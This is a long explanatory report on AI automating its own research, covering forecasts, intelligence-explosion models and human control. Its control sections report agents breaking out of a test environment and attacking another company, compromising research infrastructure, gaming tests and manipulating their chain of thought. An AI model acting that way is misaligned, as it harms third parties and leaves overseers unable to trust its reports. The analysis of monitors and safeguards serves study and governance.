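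The argument also depends on the assumption that this gap will close slowly, because taste is hard to train. An AI can learn programming from millions of attempts that a computer scores within minutes. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and even then experts often disagree. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

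The reply is that taste improves with training, like other skills. People also acquire it from experience, and a frontier company has records of far more experiments than any researcher could run in a lifetime. The company could show a model the plans for two past experiments, ask which worked better, and reward correct answers. This would train the ability to reject bad ideas, which two of the interviewed researchers considered the real bottleneck.

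Such training is plausible, but the records cover only experiments that people thought worth running, and most of them were small. A model could become excellent at predicting the results of such experiments and still judge an unfamiliar research direction badly. No published result settles the main dispute, which is whether judgement learned on questions with clear answers carries over to questions without them.

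The remaining premise is that AI cannot make up for poor research taste by trying more ideas. Computing power is limited, so testing a bad idea leaves less for testing better ones, especially when the test has to be run at large scale. With unlimited computing power, AI could test everything and keep what worked.

The length of any delay depends on how far taste lags behind coding and how fast it improves. METR found that horizons in other fields grow at similar exponential rates from different starting points. Suppose taste can be measured in the same way, and AI's horizon for research decisions is a sixteenth of its horizon for coding. Taste would need four doublings to reach today's level in coding, which would take 16 months if each doubling took four months, or four years if each took a year. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect the crossover to come later than an automated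 coder, but it does not show that the delay would be long.

### What would move the date

Tests of AI's judgement or its ability to work alone would be useful, because forecasters could learn little about either from further gains in coding. Several such tests are possible by the end of 2028.

| Observation | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs new tests for METR | METR's staff find many of them useful | They still find almost none useful, while coding scores keep rising |
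| AI predicts which ideas will work in a field absent from its training | It beats experts | It succeeds only in familiar fields |
| People and AI work on the same research task, separately and together | AI alone catches up with the mixed teams | Mixed teams stay well ahead |
| A company divides computing power between experiments | Most goes to experiments that AI designed and selected | People still select most of them |
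| AI takes over tasks from researchers | No new human tasks replace them | People keep finding new work that AI can't do |
| A company traces the gains in a new model | AI proposed and selected most of them | Most still depend on people's ideas |

METR piloted part of the research-task comparison in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, METR avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Similar gains from each new model would suggest an earlier crossover, but only a test that included a group of AIs working without people could show how close it is.

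Researchers also named milestones that would change their minds. One told Field and colleagues that AI would be making a real contribution if it proposed a new post-training approach and showed that it worked on a model with about 30 billion weights. The researcher expected this, or a large gain in the efficiency of initial training, within one or two years, meaning by autumn 2027. Another wanted to see AI train a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol has since come close by post-training Luna, but that work did not include the initial training.

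The forecasts can soon be checked. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's current forecast will have been too early, and Clark's deadline comes a year later. Forecasters should say in advance which results would change their minds. CSET warns that both sides can explain away evidence against their views, for instance by treating AI's difficulty using a mouse and keyboard either as a basic limit or as a problem that better software will soon fix.

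A missed date would also mean less if companies had slowed down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Such a short pause hardly affects a forecast for 2028, but a year-long pause across the whole industry could delay the crossover by about a year.

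## Does progress accelerate once AI does most of the work?

Progress could slow down even when AI supplies most of the improvement, because each further gain may be harder to find than the last. Most published estimates suggest that progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and never ran short of computing power for experiments. But the margin is often small, and computing power may well run short.

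### From better designers to an explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left a step implicit, namely that each better machine goes on to build another. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

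1. AI becomes better than people at designing AI. Passing the crossover roughly establishes this for one company's staff.
2. The AI that it designs is better at designing AI, and not only at other things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider an AI that becomes excellent at optimizing code, where results are easy to check, but not at finding fundamentally new methods.
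3. Each improvement reveals enough further gains to reach the next one. Yudkowsky raised this question in 2002, and it decides whether self-improvement is open-ended.
4. The improvements come faster and faster. An AI that doubled its abilities once a year could continue indefinitely without accelerating.
5. Nothing else that research needs runs short, such as computing power, data or time.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of this argument in 2010. Critics such as David Thorstad reply that the premise about accelerating growth has too little support, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues also reject Good's "unquestionably", because ideas may become harder to find as the AI improves.

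People define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for abilities that become infinite in a finite time. They call the more modest possibility a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the company adds no people or training computers. For Good's argument to get started, the crossover would have to lead to a self-sustaining acceleration.

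### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

Current models of AI progress use one number, *r*, to weigh the gains from better AI against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from the same chips.

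Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the research it does each month. By the definition of *r*, the total research done so far must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as large. The time it takes changes by a factor of

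2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but a workforce twice as large finishes it in 11 percent less time than the last one took. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 35 percent longer than the last, even with twice the workforce. The table shows the effect over ten doublings if the first takes a year.

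| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 19 days | 3.4 years |

AI does all the work in every row, so the division of work between people and AI cannot by itself explain the difference between 3 years and 53. An *r* slightly above 1 produces fairly gentle acceleration. Making software about a thousand times as efficient would take more than six years with an *r* of 1.2, compared with ten years at a steady pace.

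### Estimates of *r*

The debate over *r* grew quickly after Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in March 2025. They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown, and concluded that feedback from AI could overcome diminishing returns. Later estimates of *r* have mostly been at the lower end of their range or below it.

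Ege Erdil and colleagues studied returns to software research in 2024, including in computer chess. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a typical value of about 1.25 for these returns from their work across several fields. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The table follows Tadepalli, who collected these estimates in October 2026 and made a new one.

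| Source | Data | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several fields of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running and training language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

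Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but of the ranges that include a central estimate, only one lies entirely above 1. In Tadepalli's estimate, the efficiency of AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so efficiency has doubled slightly more often than staff. At that rate, each doubling would take only about 4 percent less time than the last.

These measurements are rough. For example, Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting everyone who published a paper in the field. Chan and colleagues point out that this leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which biases *r* if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted.

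They also describe a bias that probably makes the estimates too high. Companies made their training runs much larger during the period studied, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much more in large runs. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore have come from hardware. But most estimates cover only initial training, so they omit gains from post-training and better tools. They also treat a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, *r* understates how much AI gains by becoming smarter.

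Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

The 76 percent comes from a version of the model in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Most models assume that the pace at best doubles, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If the pace exactly doubled and *r* were still about 1.39, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. Progress would still accelerate, but the timing depends on details that the data barely constrain.

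### Acceleration while some work still needs people

The estimates so far apply to a company whose AI does all the research. Tadepalli asks instead what happens if people are always needed for some share of the tasks, but that share keeps shrinking. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if two conditions hold.

For progress to accelerate, AI's efficiency must improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research (*r* > 1), and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. Both are needed because a shortage of either human or AI labour would hold research back.

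Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the time people take on research tasks to estimate how quickly the human share shrinks. With the central values, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. That is comfortably fast enough to meet this condition, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle to acceleration.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that used different values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depends most on how quickly AI becomes more efficient, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which is the most serious objection to a self-sustaining acceleration.

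### The need for computing power

Extra AI researchers add little if a company already has more ideas than it has computing power to test. Better AI would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but the company would also need more experiments to find each new improvement once it had made the easy ones.

Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third, doubling labour alone increases research by only 26 percent. Their figures for leading AI companies imply an *r* of about 0.96, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 64 percent longer than the last. Under the same assumption, *r* would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate, higher than any of the central estimates.

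Whether AI labour could make up for a lack of chips depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using σ percent more computing power per researcher, then σ is the elasticity. (Tadepalli's σ in the earlier formula measures substitution between research tasks instead.) If σ is above 1, extra labour can keep speeding up research without any limit from the number of chips. If it is below 1, the chips impose a limit that no amount of labour can overcome. When labour and computing power have equal weight,

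Highest possible speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes how critics at Epoch AI used this kind of model. They cited an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about five or six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

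Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself, using data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour could easily replace computing power. The other gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that labour could hardly replace computing power.

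The results conflict because the two versions count computing power differently. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more computing power per researcher. If all computing power is equally useful, this suggests that companies can readily substitute it for people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment nearly as large rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If useful experiments have to be that large, this suggests that researchers can't do much without them.

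If σ is above 1, whether progress accelerates depends on whether *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, the acceleration would eventually stop unless new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that exception implausible, because progress could then explode with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI.

Their data cannot show which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and no figures for the computing power used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs 10 percent. The error would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the version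 with full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

### Replies to the objection

Davidson gives several reasons to expect less of a bottleneck than in manufacturing. The economic studies mostly covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI could increase research labour by a factor of many thousands. The studies measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. They also mainly covered short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution between labour and capital, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days.

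He also thinks it implausible that progress would be limited to less than ten times today's pace. With unlimited AI labour, a company could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of its software. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from such changes. The company could also work on the improvements that need the fewest chips, such as better tools for an existing model.

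Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of computing power. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability. The number doesn't rise if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, because those runs become more efficient too. But Davidson notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of nearly full-size experiments has fallen. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

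This shows that companies can learn a lot from small experiments. It is weaker evidence about a future in which computing power stops growing, because the companies were adding chips throughout those ten years. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company has computers large enough to use them. In that case, AI could invent excellent training methods but gain little from them until somebody built more data centres.

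Davidson estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. A thousandfold increase in AI labour would then speed up research by between 10 and 32 times if labour and computing power had equal weight. Computing power would therefore limit the acceleration more at a late stage than at the beginning. In spring 2025, before the companies published much of their data on AI's role in research, he put the chance of an explosion despite this bottleneck at 10 to 40 percent. He defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computing power in less than a year without more hardware.

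Chan and colleagues still considered the evidence on computing power mixed in September 2026. Two METR economists who worked on Cunningham's model reached a similar conclusion in a METR note (2026). They listed several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration early, but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The best test would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such an experiment cheaper.

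### Limits on time and data

The models with *r* also treat improvement as continuous, although a company has to finish building an AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time". In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would happen within four years.

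AI's abilities can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a fixed time, AI can complete only finitely many rounds before any given date, so its abilities stay finite however large each gain is. They can still grow at an accelerating rate if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the thirteenth would take three months, roughly the length of a long training run today. If each generation of models brought one doubling and companies could not shorten their training runs, progress would stop accelerating at that point and continue at one doubling every three months, four times as fast as at the start. Ord considers a path of this kind plausible, with growth speeding up as AI takes over from people, continuing at a fast but steady rate, and levelling off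 as software approaches its limits.

Companies could avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, but nobody knows how much they could gain that way. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. AI can produce its own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in a field like biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

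An acceleration might therefore affect only some abilities, or end quickly. If a program already runs at half the speed its chip allows, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because they think AI will improve some parts of model training much more than others. The bounded loops that levelled off after a few rounds showed the same pattern on a small scale.

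### Four ways to combine the crossover and acceleration

At the crossover, AI supplies only about half of the research effort, so doubling its efficiency raises the total by only about half. This makes acceleration harder to achieve than when AI does everything. If people's effort stays constant and simply adds to the AI's, and computing power is not a limit, progress begins to accelerate when

AI's share of the effort > 1/r

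The value of *r* then determines which event comes first.

| *r* | AI's share of effort when acceleration begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Never, even at 100% | Crossover without acceleration |
| 1.2 | 83% | Acceleration after the crossover |
| 2 | 50% | Crossover with immediate acceleration |
| 3 | 33% | Acceleration before the crossover |

A crossover could also happen without acceleration at a higher *r* if a chip shortage held research back. Development would be AI-dominated, but each doubling would still take longer than the last.

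If *r* is 1.2, which is close to several of the estimates, progress would accelerate only once AI did five times as much research as people. The two do equal amounts at the crossover, so AI would then need to become five times as efficient, which takes a little over two doublings. A company that saw no acceleration at the crossover could therefore still see it soon afterwards.

Progress would accelerate immediately at the crossover only if *r* were higher than any of the central estimates or if AI's contribution jumped. Such a jump could happen if a new model learned the last tasks that only people could do, taking AI's share from well below 1/*r* to well above it in one step.

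Progress can accelerate before the crossover even without a very high *r*. In Tadepalli's model, it can accelerate without end even though some tasks always need people and the AI therefore never gets most of the credit by Shapley value.

Anthropic reports that AI is already speeding up its work, but a faster pace alone does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic has also added staff and chips, and a single improvement in its tools could raise the pace only once. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to test whether better AI speeds up research enough to sustain acceleration. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

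When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported were accurate, it would amount to only 9 percent per point. The threshold is uncertain, because it assumes that doubling research effort doubles efficiency exactly once. If it doubled efficiency 1.7 times, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent. The 9 percent gain is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think newer models add more per point than older ones did.

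## What happens to human control as the AI's share grows?

People can do very little of the work on an AI system and still control it, as long as they decide which models to train, release and stop. But those decisions give them little control if they don't understand the work, have no time to consider it, or receive false reports about it, and all three problems get worse as AI does more of the work.

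### Work and authority

Passing the crossover doesn't by itself transfer control to the AI. A company's models could supply 90 percent of the improvement while its staff kept the final say. Conversely, engineers could do most of the work on a new model while an AI decided which of their changes went into it.

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. An employee who approved 500 changes a day without reading them would satisfy the proposal's wording.

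A person has to understand something to approve it meaningfully. People learn how a system works largely by building it, so they may understand less once AI builds it for them. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months, and another who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These are individual remarks, and nobody has measured how common the problem is.

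People also need time to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent working ten times as fast as a person could do ten hours of human work in that hour. Once staff order a stop, it happens quickly. OpenAI said in November that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

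Trustworthy reports matter most, because neither time nor understanding helps people who are looking at false evidence. Companies check what their models are doing partly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026). It is also becoming less useful. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their chain of thought. Some can complete complex tasks without writing one. OpenAI now also uses detectors that examine a model's internal activity, which gives people some evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

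People could lose control in three main ways: a model could pass its faults to its successors, AI could produce more work than people can check, or new abilities could arrive before anyone has tested them.

### Faults that pass to the next generation

Suppose a model that sometimes cheats on tests writes practice tasks for its successor and grades the answers. It gives high marks to some answers that cheat, so the successor learns to cheat more often. The successor then builds the next model and helps assess whether that model is safe. Anthropic is concerned that rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand in this way, until people lose control.

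An AI could also do this deliberately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, considers AI systems that AI companies use extensively for their own work. Such systems could manipulate how a company trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge whether the successors are safe.

Whether a fault grows depends on how much of it people remove. If each generation would make it *m* times as common, and people remove a fraction *c* each time, its frequency changes per generation by a factor of

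m(1 − c)

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and would triple in each generation if left uncorrected. If people remove half of it each time, it grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation and appears in about 1 of every 170 tasks after ten generations. If they remove 80 percent, it shrinks by 40 percent per generation and almost disappears. In this example, they must remove two thirds each time to keep the fault rate constant.

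There is good evidence that current models have such faults. Anthropic's research agents gamed their tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026. The evidence that faults grow from one generation to the next is much weaker. Anthropic presents such growth as a possibility and says that how alignment would turn out if AI built itself is among the things it is least certain about.

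One objection is that companies test and retrain every generation, and better models may also be better at finding faults. Anthropic thinks AI could solve alignment problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop development if it can't solve them. But cheating raises a model's score, so keeping the best-scoring version may select for cheating, as happened in some bounded loops. Detecting this cheating requires tests that the model's builders, human or AI, did not use in training.

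### More output than people can check

When AI produces work faster than people can review it, a company can let the work wait or have AI review it too. Waiting wastes much of the benefit of automation, so competition pushes companies towards AI review. People then see only what the AI reviewer passes on. If similar models write and check the work, they may overlook the same errors.

This has already begun at Anthropic, where Claude now checks every proposed code change. The volume of code is also rising elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about one billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

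But people may not need to read everything. OpenAI's monitoring system runs simple detectors on every token a model produces. These flag possible problems for more thorough AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning, and staff see only the most serious cases. OpenAI estimates that the system takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Anthropic plans a similar system, which it calls "eyes on everything", to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

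Such systems reduce the human work but do not remove it. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and the monitors wrongly alert staff to 1 in 10,000 of them. If each of the 100 false alarms takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs about six people working on them full time. If the agents take a hundred times as many actions, it will need more than 600 people or much more accurate monitors. It could make the monitors less sensitive, but they would then miss more real problems.

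Monitors also have to cover the right activity. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Automated monitoring is still the best answer to this problem, provided people regularly test the monitors and the company slows down when it can't investigate the alarms.

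### New abilities before anyone has tested them

A company usually has to train a model to find out what it can do. The company then tests for dangerous abilities, designs safeguards and tests those too. If AI makes models improve faster but the testing and safeguard work takes as long as before, staff will spend more of their time using models whose abilities nobody fully knows.

The first step can take weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. It confirmed this 25 days later in *Path to Astra*, which describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Regular reporting is slower. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If AI compressed a year of progress into a month, each report would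 cover three to six years of progress at the earlier pace.

Many researchers share this concern. Of the 25 AI researchers Field (2026) interviewed for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised what he calls adaptation lag, a widening gap between AI's abilities and institutions' understanding of them. Eighteen thought automating AI research would make other dangers worse, for example by giving people less time to prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks. Of the 20 who discussed what companies would do with models capable of automating this research, only four expected a public release. If companies keep such models for their own research, outsiders will have even less opportunity to test them.

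The main reply is that automated research can speed up safety work too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and help defend critical infrastructure. In a five-day Anthropic experiment, AI agents outperformed two researchers at safety research, but Anthropic saw no clear gain when it tried one of the agents' methods on a production model. Safety research often has no reliable way to score results, so AI may speed it up less than it speeds up programming.

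Safety work does not have to speed up as much as model development if it starts with time to spare. Suppose a company builds a new model every 12 months and needs six months to make each one safe. If AI cuts the time between models to three months, safety work only needs to become twice as fast to keep up. If it becomes only 1.5 times as fast, it takes four months, and the next model arrives before the previous one is safe.

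Pachocki also argues that building defences requires much smarter models, and he considers this the strongest reason to keep training them quickly. Kahn calls this argument circular. It makes sense if the threat is criminals or rivals with powerful AI, because a company with a trustworthy model could help defend against them. It is much weaker if the company can't trust its own model, because the defence would then depend on the system that people need protection from. Pachocki himself says no company understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

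### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of AI-driven research that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's current definition is from July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for faster progress and another for full automation. The stages in the last column are inferred from the definitions, and none of the companies uses Yudkowsky's scale.

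| Threshold | What triggers it | What it requires | Probable stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI plausibly helps to double the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical work, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report | Rough equality or AI in the lead; the doubling could come earlier |
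| OpenAI: High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls | Strongly programmer-dominated |
| OpenAI: Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | AI in the lead; the faster progress could come earlier |
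| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Any stage from strongly programmer-dominated upwards |
| Google DeepMind: automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with the strongest protection in the framework | Rough equality or AI in the lead |

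A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

None of these thresholds depends directly on whether people or AI contribute more. In the simple model where people's effort and the difficulty of research stay constant, AI supplies 1 − 1/*s* of the effort when progress is *s* times as fast as before. Anthropic's doubling would then coincide with the crossover at 50 percent, and OpenAI's fivefold increase would come when AI supplied 80 percent. A company could reach either speed before AI supplied that share if its AI made people much more productive but achieved little alone.

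In July, Anthropic decided that AI which contributes a great deal but only prevents a slowdown would not meet the speed criterion, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. An AI that did most of the work while progress stayed steady would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold only if it could replace the entire research staff. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the speed criterion, but that criterion also requires signs of further acceleration.

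OpenAI is the only one of the three whose threshold requires a halt. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks of its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has said that it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because the least careful companies would then set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that its model is safe. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

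Google DeepMind does not require a safety case for further development, so it could keep training a model while working on one. It can also accept weaker security if other models with similar abilities have weaker security. The frontierrisk critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework's latest version is an improvement but still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

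Even OpenAI's halt may be short. Its framework has the same rule for critical cybersecurity abilities, and Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI restricted work on the model, introduced stronger safeguards and began to release it within days of confirming that it had passed the threshold. The rule therefore set conditions for continuing, and if the self-improvement threshold worked the same way, the safety of the next step would depend on how demanding OpenAI made them. The company said in August that it would revise the framework.

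### OpenAI's pause and where the computing power went

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Other research continued or soon resumed, and most of the Astra experiments between July 20 and August 6 tested the new safeguards. On August 18, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI looked for more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

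The pause shows that people at OpenAI could still stop important work at considerable cost to the company. But they stopped it only after the agents had attacked another company, so the pause is weaker evidence that people would notice a problem in time.

After OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7, most of the computing power this freed went to other models. The amount used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

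OpenAI concludes that computing power will move to other uses when a company introduces new controls. Restricting one model can still reduce danger if that model is much more capable than the others. But it may not slow AI research much overall, because experiments on weaker models can produce methods that later improve the restricted one.

### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatories. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison gave the number as 1,324. The signatories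 included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both of their companies endorsed the statement.

The Decoder notes that the statement's signatories called for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause. This probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about whether a pause is necessary yet. It also means that signing committed nobody to anything. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies may all prefer a slower pace, but each would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

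### Mandatory disclosure

OpenAI believes governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Field goes further and recommends that Congress question company leaders and senior researchers under oath. He also wants a US government centre to test for itself how long a task AI can complete, publish forecasts, and interview researchers anonymously.

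Disclosure would at least give outsiders earlier warning. Voluntary reports leave gaps. For example, Kahn mentions evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. But publishing detailed figures could help rivals, and companies might choose the definitions that made them look best. Field's interviewees also disagreed about thresholds, because a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain danger less well.

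A common measure would make it harder to choose flattering definitions. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports that Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity scores would be easy to compare, but better tools could make a company's agents much better at research without changing the underlying model's perplexity.

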